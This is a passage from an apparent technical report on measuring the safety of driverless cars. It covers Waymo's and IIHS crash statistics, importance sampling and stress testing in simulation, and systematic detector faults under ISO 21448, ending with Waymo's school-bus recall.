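| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Good prior evidence can therefore reduce the driving needed by about three quarters, but that reduction is only as well justified as the starting figure of 90%. An assessor who starts at 95% has already assumed the conclusion, so they need no driving at all.

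The formula also stops working after a single death. The least favourable prior then puts all of the assessor's confidence on a death rate of exactly zero, which the death disproves, so the claim has no remaining support. Assessors avoid this by adding a second claim, such as a lower limit on the death rate any real car could achieve. This limit is easy to defend because other drivers will sometimes crash into even a perfect car.

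### Waymo's record

Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, Waymo's fleet has driven almost exactly the distance in their first calculation. By the end of June 2026, it had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. These figures, released in September, were still the company's latest in late November. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet is adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

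| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts here are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided. The intervals assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human benchmark is exact. Waymo uses an exact Poisson method for its own crash rates and a binomial method for the reductions. The results have changed little with more miles. At 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 82% in crashes with injuries, 83% in crashes with airbag deployment and 92% in crashes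 with serious injuries.

In these cities, Waymo's cars also had fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (7, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark) and cyclists (9, compared with 65). The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions. There were 88 with injuries, compared with 169 expected, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from every company operating automated vehicles. It includes crashes regardless of fault but leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but a Waymo car could cause other vehicles to collide without affecting the figures.

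The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because about 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting human crashes per vehicle mile, while counting each Waymo car in a crash, would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

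A crash counts as serious only if the police report describes an injury as incapacitating or fatal. In June 2026, for example, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA, mentions serious injuries to the SUV's driver. Waymo would still count the crash as serious only if the police used one of those two categories. If Waymo can't get the police report in time, it records the severity as unknown. With only three serious crashes in the data, a few missing ones could change the rate considerably. But even if nine were missing, the total would be 12, still 79% below the expected 58.

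### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for July 2021 to December 2024. It found the reductions that Streetsblog reported, 68% for all crashes and 81% for crashes with injuries. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or were not really crashes, and two more whose descriptions were too incomplete.

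That left 736. Many were too minor for a human driver to report, so the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and kept both groups to avoid favouring the driverless cars. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
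|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result means very little because it is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Fourteen of the 64 crashes caused known injuries. Waymo's cars seldom ran into the vehicle in front, but other drivers ran into them at 0.60 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.03.

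The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles, too few to measure the danger to people outside cars. It found one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data fit both a large reduction and a large increase.

The two sets of results agree well on injuries, but their benchmarks for San Francisco are very different. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference between the benchmarks in Phoenix and most of it in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still about 3.6 times higher after the correction. Geography probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, because the IIHS benchmark covers Oakland and other surrounding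 areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's weighting fits its driving better, but the higher benchmark also makes its cars compare more favorably with human drivers.

Lowering the benchmark for serious-injury crashes shows how much the result depends on it. At Waymo's benchmark, 58 such crashes would be expected, more than half of them in San Francisco. Dividing the San Francisco portion by 3.6 lowers the total to about 34. Waymo's three crashes would still be a reduction of about 91%, with a 95% interval starting at roughly 74%. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries in these cities is therefore strong, even if the exact percentage is uncertain.

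### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. It acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it includes fatal crashes in the "serious injury or worse" group.

Driverless Waymo cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car and died after a second vehicle struck him.

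These crashes should be included when measuring how often Waymo's cars are involved in deaths, even though Waymo was not to blame, because the benchmark for human drivers also includes fatal crashes that other people caused. Blame matters for the separate question of whether the software made a mistake.

The IIHS study provides a rough benchmark. It counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in each fatal crash. The study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the human rate, about 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and the chance of none would be e^(−1.1), or 33%, so Waymo's record provides almost no evidence about its rate of fatal crashes.

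At the same rate, about six involvements would be expected over 271.3 million miles. If the two crashes described above were the only ones by June 2026, the best estimate is that Waymo's rate is a third of the human rate. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer involvements about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.04 to 1.2 times the human rate, which means the data are compatible with a car 25 times safer than human drivers or slightly more dangerous.

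On this benchmark, the result would become significant at about 286 million miles with no further fatal crash, or at about 352 million with one more. Waymo's fleet can reach 286 million miles within months, but this would still not be conclusive, because checking the result at every quarterly update makes it more likely to appear significant by chance at some point.

The benchmark may also be too high for Waymo's driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving on slow streets, the expected number of fatal crashes would be lower than six, and Waymo's two would be less impressive.

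Waymo offers the sharp drop in serious injuries as indirect evidence that its cars prevent deaths, along with a study in which its software avoided most simulated versions of past fatal crashes. A car that prevents serious crashes probably prevents deaths too, but not necessarily in the same proportion. A driverless car could be very good at avoiding the usual kinds of crash and occasionally fail in a way that is almost always fatal, and three serious crashes are too few to determine how such failures might be distributed.

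### Average drivers and better ones

Critics say the human benchmark is too easy to beat. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their objection that Waymo compares cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works.

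Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so comparing them with newer cars reduced their advantage only slightly. Automatic braking also mainly prevents a car from running into the one in front, which would not explain why Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The objection that the results reflect newer equipment is therefore weak, though the study is partly Waymo's own work.

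Drunk and reckless drivers are harder to exclude, because nobody records how many miles they drive. In the earlier calculation, leaving them out lowered the death rate by at most 59%. If the rate of serious crashes also fell by 59%, the expected number would drop from 58 to about 24, and Waymo's three would still be 87% fewer. The same adjustment would reduce the six expected fatal crashes to between two and a half and four, so the two that occurred would be no evidence of an improvement over sober, law-abiding drivers.

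Another approach is to compare the car with an attentive driver in a single crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said its car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that by its own model a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at 14. This comparison covers reactions after the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly because other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo has used this kind of model when deciding whether to release software, but can't derive a crash rate from it without knowing how many miles people drive attentively.

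### Roads, weather and missing reports

Waymo's cars work on pre-mapped urban roads, which analysts have raised as a limitation (Quartz, 2026). Both comparisons exclude motorways for human drivers too, so avoiding them gives Waymo no unfair advantage. None of the five cities has much snow, so snow affects neither side. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, but this probably doesn't make its cars look safer than they are. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

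These replies support the comparison on the roads where Waymo operates. They provide no evidence about motorways or snow. A city with different traffic would be a new operational design domain, where the developer would need to collect evidence.

Differences in reporting mostly make driverless cars look worse. IIHS estimates that human drivers don't report about half of all crashes, while until 2025 federal rules required companies to report almost any contact. Waymo's correction for injury crashes makes its cars look better by raising the human benchmark. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. A stricter comparison uses the uncorrected IIHS rate of 1.49 and Waymo's full rate of 0.67, which includes injuries too minor for most people to report. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower.

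Both studies nevertheless rely on Waymo for the number of miles and on its staff for descriptions of crashes. Companies are legally required to report crashes, but Waymo's competitor Cruise failed to report one fully in 2023, after its driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. However, Waymo's injury rate would equal its human benchmark only if the company had overstated its mileage more than fivefold or hidden over 800 injury crashes, and neither is plausible for a fleet that operates in public view. Waymo also publishes the data behind its comparison, and Waymo (2025) links to earlier versions and explains changes in method.

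Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and traffic jams, Infobae reports. Better data would not resolve this objection, because an accurate average can hide a systematic fault, as Waymo's recalls illustrate.

### New software and other companies

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. A new version may be better, but it can also introduce a fault that no earlier car had. The Poisson calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which an update can change, so strictly speaking the miles driven before an update are evidence about a different system.

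Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it assesses each new version separately before release. Combining versions also has precedent, since studies of automatic braking often group several manufacturers. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past performance, but predicting how the next version will perform also requires assuming that the update has not made the car more dangerous.

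That assumption matters more for some types of crash than for others. A version used for a whole quarter would drive about 50 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo's benchmark predicts about 11 serious crashes for human drivers, so five or fewer would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the version was safer. But the benchmark predicts only about one fatal crash, so even a quarter without any would reveal little about deaths. A company that updates its software several times a year may therefore never drive far enough with one version to measure its death rate.

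A prior based on earlier versions could reduce the test distance required, if the developer can show what the update changed and why the old evidence still applies. The developer has to show this through engineering analysis, because the new version has driven too few miles to demonstrate it.

Crash rates for other companies are often unavailable. The companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* notes that Waymo's competitors do not volunteer their mileage. The IIHS study identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person would probably have reported to the police, but the researchers could not say whether this was a high or low rate. Tesla publishes safety figures for its driver-assistance software, but a human driver supervises those cars, so the figures measure the software and the driver together and can't be used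 as a rate of crashes per driverless mile.

IIHS wants NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Discussing a large-scale expansion in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says, "The present data collection system isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring." Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. If other companies haven't published their miles, a city deciding whether to admit them can't use Waymo's record as a substitute, because their cars have different sensors, software and rules for when to stop.

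## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator lets a developer test driving software in dangerous scenes without endangering anyone, and repeat the tests for every new version. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. But most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, and the results are useful only if the simulation is close enough to the real world.

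### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, draws scenes at random with the frequencies they have on the road and counts the crashes. If the probability of a crash is p per run, n runs produce np crashes on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np):

relative error ≈ √(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. If the car crashes in one run in a million, that takes 100 million runs.

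In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) took just over 26 hours to run 2,000 random simulations of a self-driving truck, or about 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the paper's rate of $1.20 per hour of computing. A large company could spread the runs for one scenario over many machines, but it would have to repeat them for every other scenario and every software update.

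### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenes more common in the simulation and then corrects the result. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulation, and let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability μ is a sum over all scenes, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

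μ = Σ p(x) × I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

The second sum is an average over scenes drawn from q. The developer can therefore draw n scenes from q and calculate:

estimate of μ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each crash is weighted by p/q, which is small if the simulation makes that scene much more common than it is in real driving. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every scene in which a crash can happen.

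For example, suppose that the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000, and that the car under test crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in a million encounters. The developer makes the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of all runs, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 100 crashes:

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 1 / 1,000,000

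The error is again about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

Suppose the car has a second fault, unknown to the developer, that causes a crash in one ordinary encounter in a million. The true rate is then two in a million. Only 10,000 of the runs are ordinary encounters, so there is a 99% chance that the second kind of crash never appears, in which case the developer reports half the true rate with a small margin of error. If it does appear, that single crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimates still average out to the true rate over many such studies, but a developer who runs only one will probably be misled.

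Early applications dealt with short, simple scenes. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied importance sampling to lane changes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a whole driving system, including its perception, on a simulated highway and needed 2 to 20 times less computation than random simulation. Longer scenes are harder because the weight of a scene is the product of the weights of all the changes in it. With 1,000 changes, each making a scene 1% more or less likely, the weight could range from 0.00004 to 21,000, and a few runs could dominate the estimate.

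### The dense reinforcement learning study

The best-known attempt to solve this problem is a 2023 Nature paper by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues. It builds on their earlier method, which changes other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments. The rest of the scene keeps its natural probabilities, so it doesn't affect the importance weight.

A neural network learned which manoeuvres to use through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that the network would have had almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and joined the critical moments together. They called the method "dense" for this reason.

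In Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles*, researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ hybrid through virtual traffic on a 4-kilometre highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The car had been converted to Level 4 with the open-source driving software Autoware. They reported that their method estimated safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) puts the reduction in test miles at 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. The same factor would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 27,500.

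That comparison is too favorable, since the study estimated crash rates and severities in simulated traffic rather than deaths on real roads. The car's cameras also couldn't see the virtual vehicles on the track, so the researchers gave the software information about them. The test is good evidence about how the software responds to other vehicles, but much weaker evidence about whether it would detect them.

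*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which Feng co-wrote, describes another problem with the earlier method, which chose dangerous manoeuvres using a stand-in model of the car. If the real car has weaknesses that the stand-in lacks, the test will rarely expose them and may underestimate the crash rate, as with the unknown fault in the braking example. The researchers instead use several stand-ins and adjust the mixture as results come in. This worked better than the earlier method in simulated overtaking, but it could still miss a weakness that none of the stand-ins shares.

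Another approach, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a crash in stages. A developer might first estimate how often two vehicles come within 10 metres of each other, then how often those encounters become closer than 5 metres, and so on. If there are six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the probability of a crash is one in a million, but no stage requires a huge number of runs. Industry engineers consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used similar techniques but found them hard to apply to realistic scenes because of the number of variables.

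### Searching for failures

To fix the software, an engineer needs examples of failures more than a precise failure rate. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a crash. Warner and colleagues, from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics, applied it to a commercial truck planner, which chooses the truck's path and speed. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the search algorithm adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

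The algorithm earns a higher reward for errors that are more probable. It receives a penalty if a run ends without a collision, and the penalty is larger if the vehicles stayed further apart. A second method trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its error sequences, produces new ones, and repeats the process. Both methods had 1,000 training runs before the final comparison.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
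|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | None | Not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | About 95% | $0.02 |
| Generative search | 300 | About 3% | $0.52 |

Both methods chose errors that would cause collisions, so neither percentage is the truck's crash rate. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, which provides only a weak limit: the crash rate is probably below one in 670 runs under the assumed errors.

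The generative search found fewer collisions than stress testing, but they were more varied and involved errors that were far more likely to occur. Stress testing tended to repeat one pattern. The truck's brakes could not have prevented four of the nine collisions that the generative search found, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner. This distinction helps engineers decide what to repair.

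The simulation drew position errors from an assumed bell curve rather than from measurements of real sensors. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, their standard deviation was 2 metres along the road. Warner and colleagues treat this as the worst performance a sensor specification would allow, so a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. But the simulation assumes that errors are independent from one moment to the next, so the specification doesn't cover a detector that loses the other vehicle for two full seconds, the kind of long miss that makes frame accuracy misleading.

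A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, so the software may be safe or the algorithm may have searched the wrong part.

### Covering a catalogue of scenarios

A third aim is to check that the car has been through every type of situation in its operational design domain. Engineers divide the domain by weather, lighting, road type and other conditions, then test each combination. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate failure estimate for each situation and combine them:

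overall failure probability = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

Combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations. When Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of people and vehicles, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single average had hidden. But ten conditions with five values each give nearly 10 million situations, and a catalogue leaves out any that nobody thought of.

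Even when simulated tests cover every situation, the developer needs to know how common each one is to calculate an overall failure rate. If a detector fails in one encounter per million in clear weather and 100 per million in heavy rain, its overall failure rate is about two per million when 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain and about four per million when 3% do.

### Learned simulators

Traditional simulators use equations that engineers wrote for vehicle motion, sensors and traffic. Others reconstruct a recorded scene and let the car take a slightly different path through it. A newer kind, called a world model, is a neural network trained largely on video. It generates the next moments of a scene in response to the car's actions.

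In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather or the time of day by typing a description. It can also generate events the fleet has never recorded, such as an encounter with an elephant. The announcement includes many example scenes but no measurements of their realism.

Marcus and Davis's doubts about validating machine learning apply to such a simulator as well as to the car. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that world models learn mostly from recorded driving, in which some actions are rare. If the software under test swerves at the last moment, the simulator may have been trained on few examples of what happens next, even though what happens next could decide whether there is a crash.

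The most common scores for realism compare the statistics of generated and real video. Oefinger and colleagues found these scores to be a poor guide to safety testing when they compared two driving models, Vista and Epona, because the model with the better visual quality was worse at following the car's actions.

Comparing how traffic behaves is more informative. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares 1,715 simulated vehicles with recorded ones by their acceleration, relative speed and time to collision. Researchers can also check whether the driving software reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the positions the software planned for four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. This agreement is impressive for ordinary driving, but disagreement in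 one frame in a hundred could easily distort the estimate of a one-in-a-million failure.

The most direct way to check a simulator is to compare its results with those of real tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the company's simulator ranked six versions of its driving software in the same order as real-vehicle tests. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.88 for hazardous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. With only six versions, however, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. The simulated failure rates could also be wrong even if the ranking is correct, since a simulator that halved every rate would produce the same order.

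Oefinger and colleagues would accept a world model's results as safety evidence only if its developers had shown this kind of agreement with real outcomes. They would also require the simulator to detect and reject scenes too different from its training data, but they acknowledge that no general method for this exists yet.

### When the simulator is wrong

Importance sampling reduces the error from having too few runs, but not errors in the models of traffic and sensors or in the assumed frequency of each scene. In the braking example, if drivers brake hard in one encounter in 2,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

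*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. These differences can create false confidence when the simulation is easier than real driving, or false alarms when it contains unrealistic faults. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one type of measure, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion or safety outcomes, and even those 61 don't establish which differences change a test's result.

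One response is to calibrate the simulator with road data. This is easier than measuring the crash rate directly, because the events that lead to crashes are more common than crashes. In the example, estimating the frequency of hard braking to within 10% would take about a million real encounters, compared with 100 million for crashes. The simulated drivers must also react realistically. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) notes that many calibrated models respond only to the vehicle directly ahead, whereas real drivers also respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

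A company with a large fleet can also compare the simulator's predictions with its road record. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to measure its injury crash rate to within about 7%, so a simulator that predicted twice as many would clearly be wrong. A correct prediction would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the simulator was right about fatal crashes.

Track tests use real brakes, tyres and road surfaces. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in simulation recur only partly on physical vehicles, so repeating them on a track can identify false alarms. This is less useful for correcting false confidence in a vehicle's safety, because engineers can't repeat a failure that the simulator never produced.

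Statistical methods can also correct a simulator with a small number of real tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run some scenes both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimate = average of the simulation-only results + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

If the simulator is consistently too optimistic, the second term corrects for this. In a test at intersections, Luo and colleagues measured the car's closest distance to another vehicle. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired episodes with 781 extra simulations gave the same precision as 807 real episodes. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the basic method saved almost no real tests. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, which reduced the real tests needed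 from 200 to 145.

Luo and colleagues estimate average performance and say that rare, extreme outcomes need separate treatment. If a car crashes once in a million episodes, 138 real episodes will almost certainly include no crash, so the correction can't show whether the simulated crash rate is too low.

For deaths, simulation is therefore most useful as prior evidence in the conservative Bayesian calculation, where greater initial confidence reduces the amount of test driving required. The assessor would have to justify that confidence with evidence that the simulator correctly represents fatal crashes, not just ordinary driving.

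## Repeatable faults behind a good average

A crash rate, whether measured on the road or in a simulator, is an average over many situations, so it can be low even if the car fails every time in one rare situation. The cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they share that weakness, and the same group of people may face it repeatedly.

### Random and systematic faults

Replacing a chip with another of the same design can fix a random hardware failure but not a systematic fault. Under IEC 61508, engineers can eliminate a systematic fault only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) applies the standard's definition to learned models and counts biased training data as a systematic fault, much like a bug in ordinary software.

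Safety researchers disagree about whether to give repeatable faults a failure rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and doesn't help engineers find the design flaws behind them. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) defends numerical targets for learned components, because some systematic faults will probably remain after testing and add to the overall failure rate. A rate helps a regulator decide whether a car should be on the road, but it can hide large differences in risk between people.

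A hypothetical city has a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each of which encounters 100 pedestrians a day. The fleet could use either of two detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 100,000 on average. Detector A misses people at random, while detector B misses everyone wrapped in a foil blanket, the kind runners receive after a marathon, and nobody else. On an ordinary day, one pedestrian in 100,000 is wrapped in such a blanket.

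| Expected misses across the fleet | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 1 |
| Marathon day, when one pedestrian in 100 wears a foil blanket | 1 | 1,000 |
| One homeless person who always wears a foil blanket and encounters ten of the cars a week, over a year | 0.005 | 520 |
| Ordinary day, after engineers find and repair the foil blanket fault | 1 | 0 |

Detector B is far more dangerous than A for some people until engineers discover the fault, and safer than A afterwards. Discovering it may take a while, because a test on 10,000 randomly chosen pedestrians has about a 90% chance of including no one in a foil blanket, in which case B gets a perfect score.

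Human drivers have repeatable faults too, but they don't all have the same ones. If one driver in 1,000 always overlooked foil blankets, there would be about one miss at the marathon that day instead of 1,000.

Real neural networks are more like B than A, because they repeat their mistakes. Their errors can look random if they are scattered over many unrelated scenes, or if small changes in the image alter the result in borderline cases.

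### Why learned models have blind spots

Developers minimise average loss, so training gives little weight to rare situations. If ten of a million training images show foil blankets, getting all ten wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to the error rate.

Developers can add more training examples of a situation once they know about it. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it can cover every situation, especially since a new sensor may need new training data. The situations she lists include lane markings partly covered by snow, a sign behind a branch, and a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that developers can cover enough situations to make a car safe on average, but it doesn't show that they have found them all.

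Distribution shift can make a rare situation common, as the marathon does, or break a pattern that the model relied on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Google model that estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches. It worked well at first, but by 2013 it predicted twice as much flu as there was, apparently because people had begun to search differently, partly in response to changes in Google's product. Google abandoned the project in 2015. A driverless car could face a similar problem if a city introduced a new kind of scooter or changed the markings on its roadworks.

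A model can also learn a shortcut feature, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what matters. Suppose a detector has to recognise when a school bus has extended its stop arm, and every such bus in the training images also has flashing red lights. The network may learn to detect only the lights. It would then score perfectly on held-out images from the same source but fail on a bus with broken lights. Software that learns by imitating human drivers can pick up shortcuts in the same way.

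### Hazardous with nothing broken

A detector that misses foil blankets may be running exactly as programmed on hardware with no faults. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't fully cover this kind of hazard. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses it. The standard defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies".

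An insufficiency may be in the specification, such as when nobody decided what the car should do at a flooded road, or in performance, such as when a detector is too weak in fog. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency a triggering condition.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas, illustrated here with the foil blanket example:

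| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in a raincoat, whom the detector finds in tests | Area 2: a pedestrian in a foil blanket, after engineers discover the fault |
| Unknown | Area 4: a costume that nobody tested but the detector handles correctly | Area 3: a pedestrian in a foil blanket, before anyone notices the fault |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. Testing and analysis move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and a repair then moves them to area 1, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes.

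The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). A thousand hazards that each arise once in 10 billion miles add up to one dangerous event in 10 million miles. A single hazard that arises once in 100,000 miles produces 100 times as many dangerous events.

Developers can evaluate the risk of known scenarios directly. For unknown ones, the standard requires statistical evidence that they are rare enough, and *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that it suggests for assessing the remaining risk. One simple way to estimate how much is still unknown comes from I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

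chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

If a fleet has recorded a million unusual events, and 50 kinds have happened only once, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about one in 20,000. Many new events will be harmless, so the chance of a new hazard is lower. But the estimate assumes that the mix of events stays the same and that engineers would recognise a new kind of event.

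The four areas also apply only to a particular version of the software. An update can turn a scenario the car used to handle well into an unknown hazard, as one of Waymo's updates appears to have done with stopped school buses.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars are also designed not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way, and by mid-September it was in wide use. In some cases, after a car had stopped for a school bus, the new software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report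 25E084* (2025).

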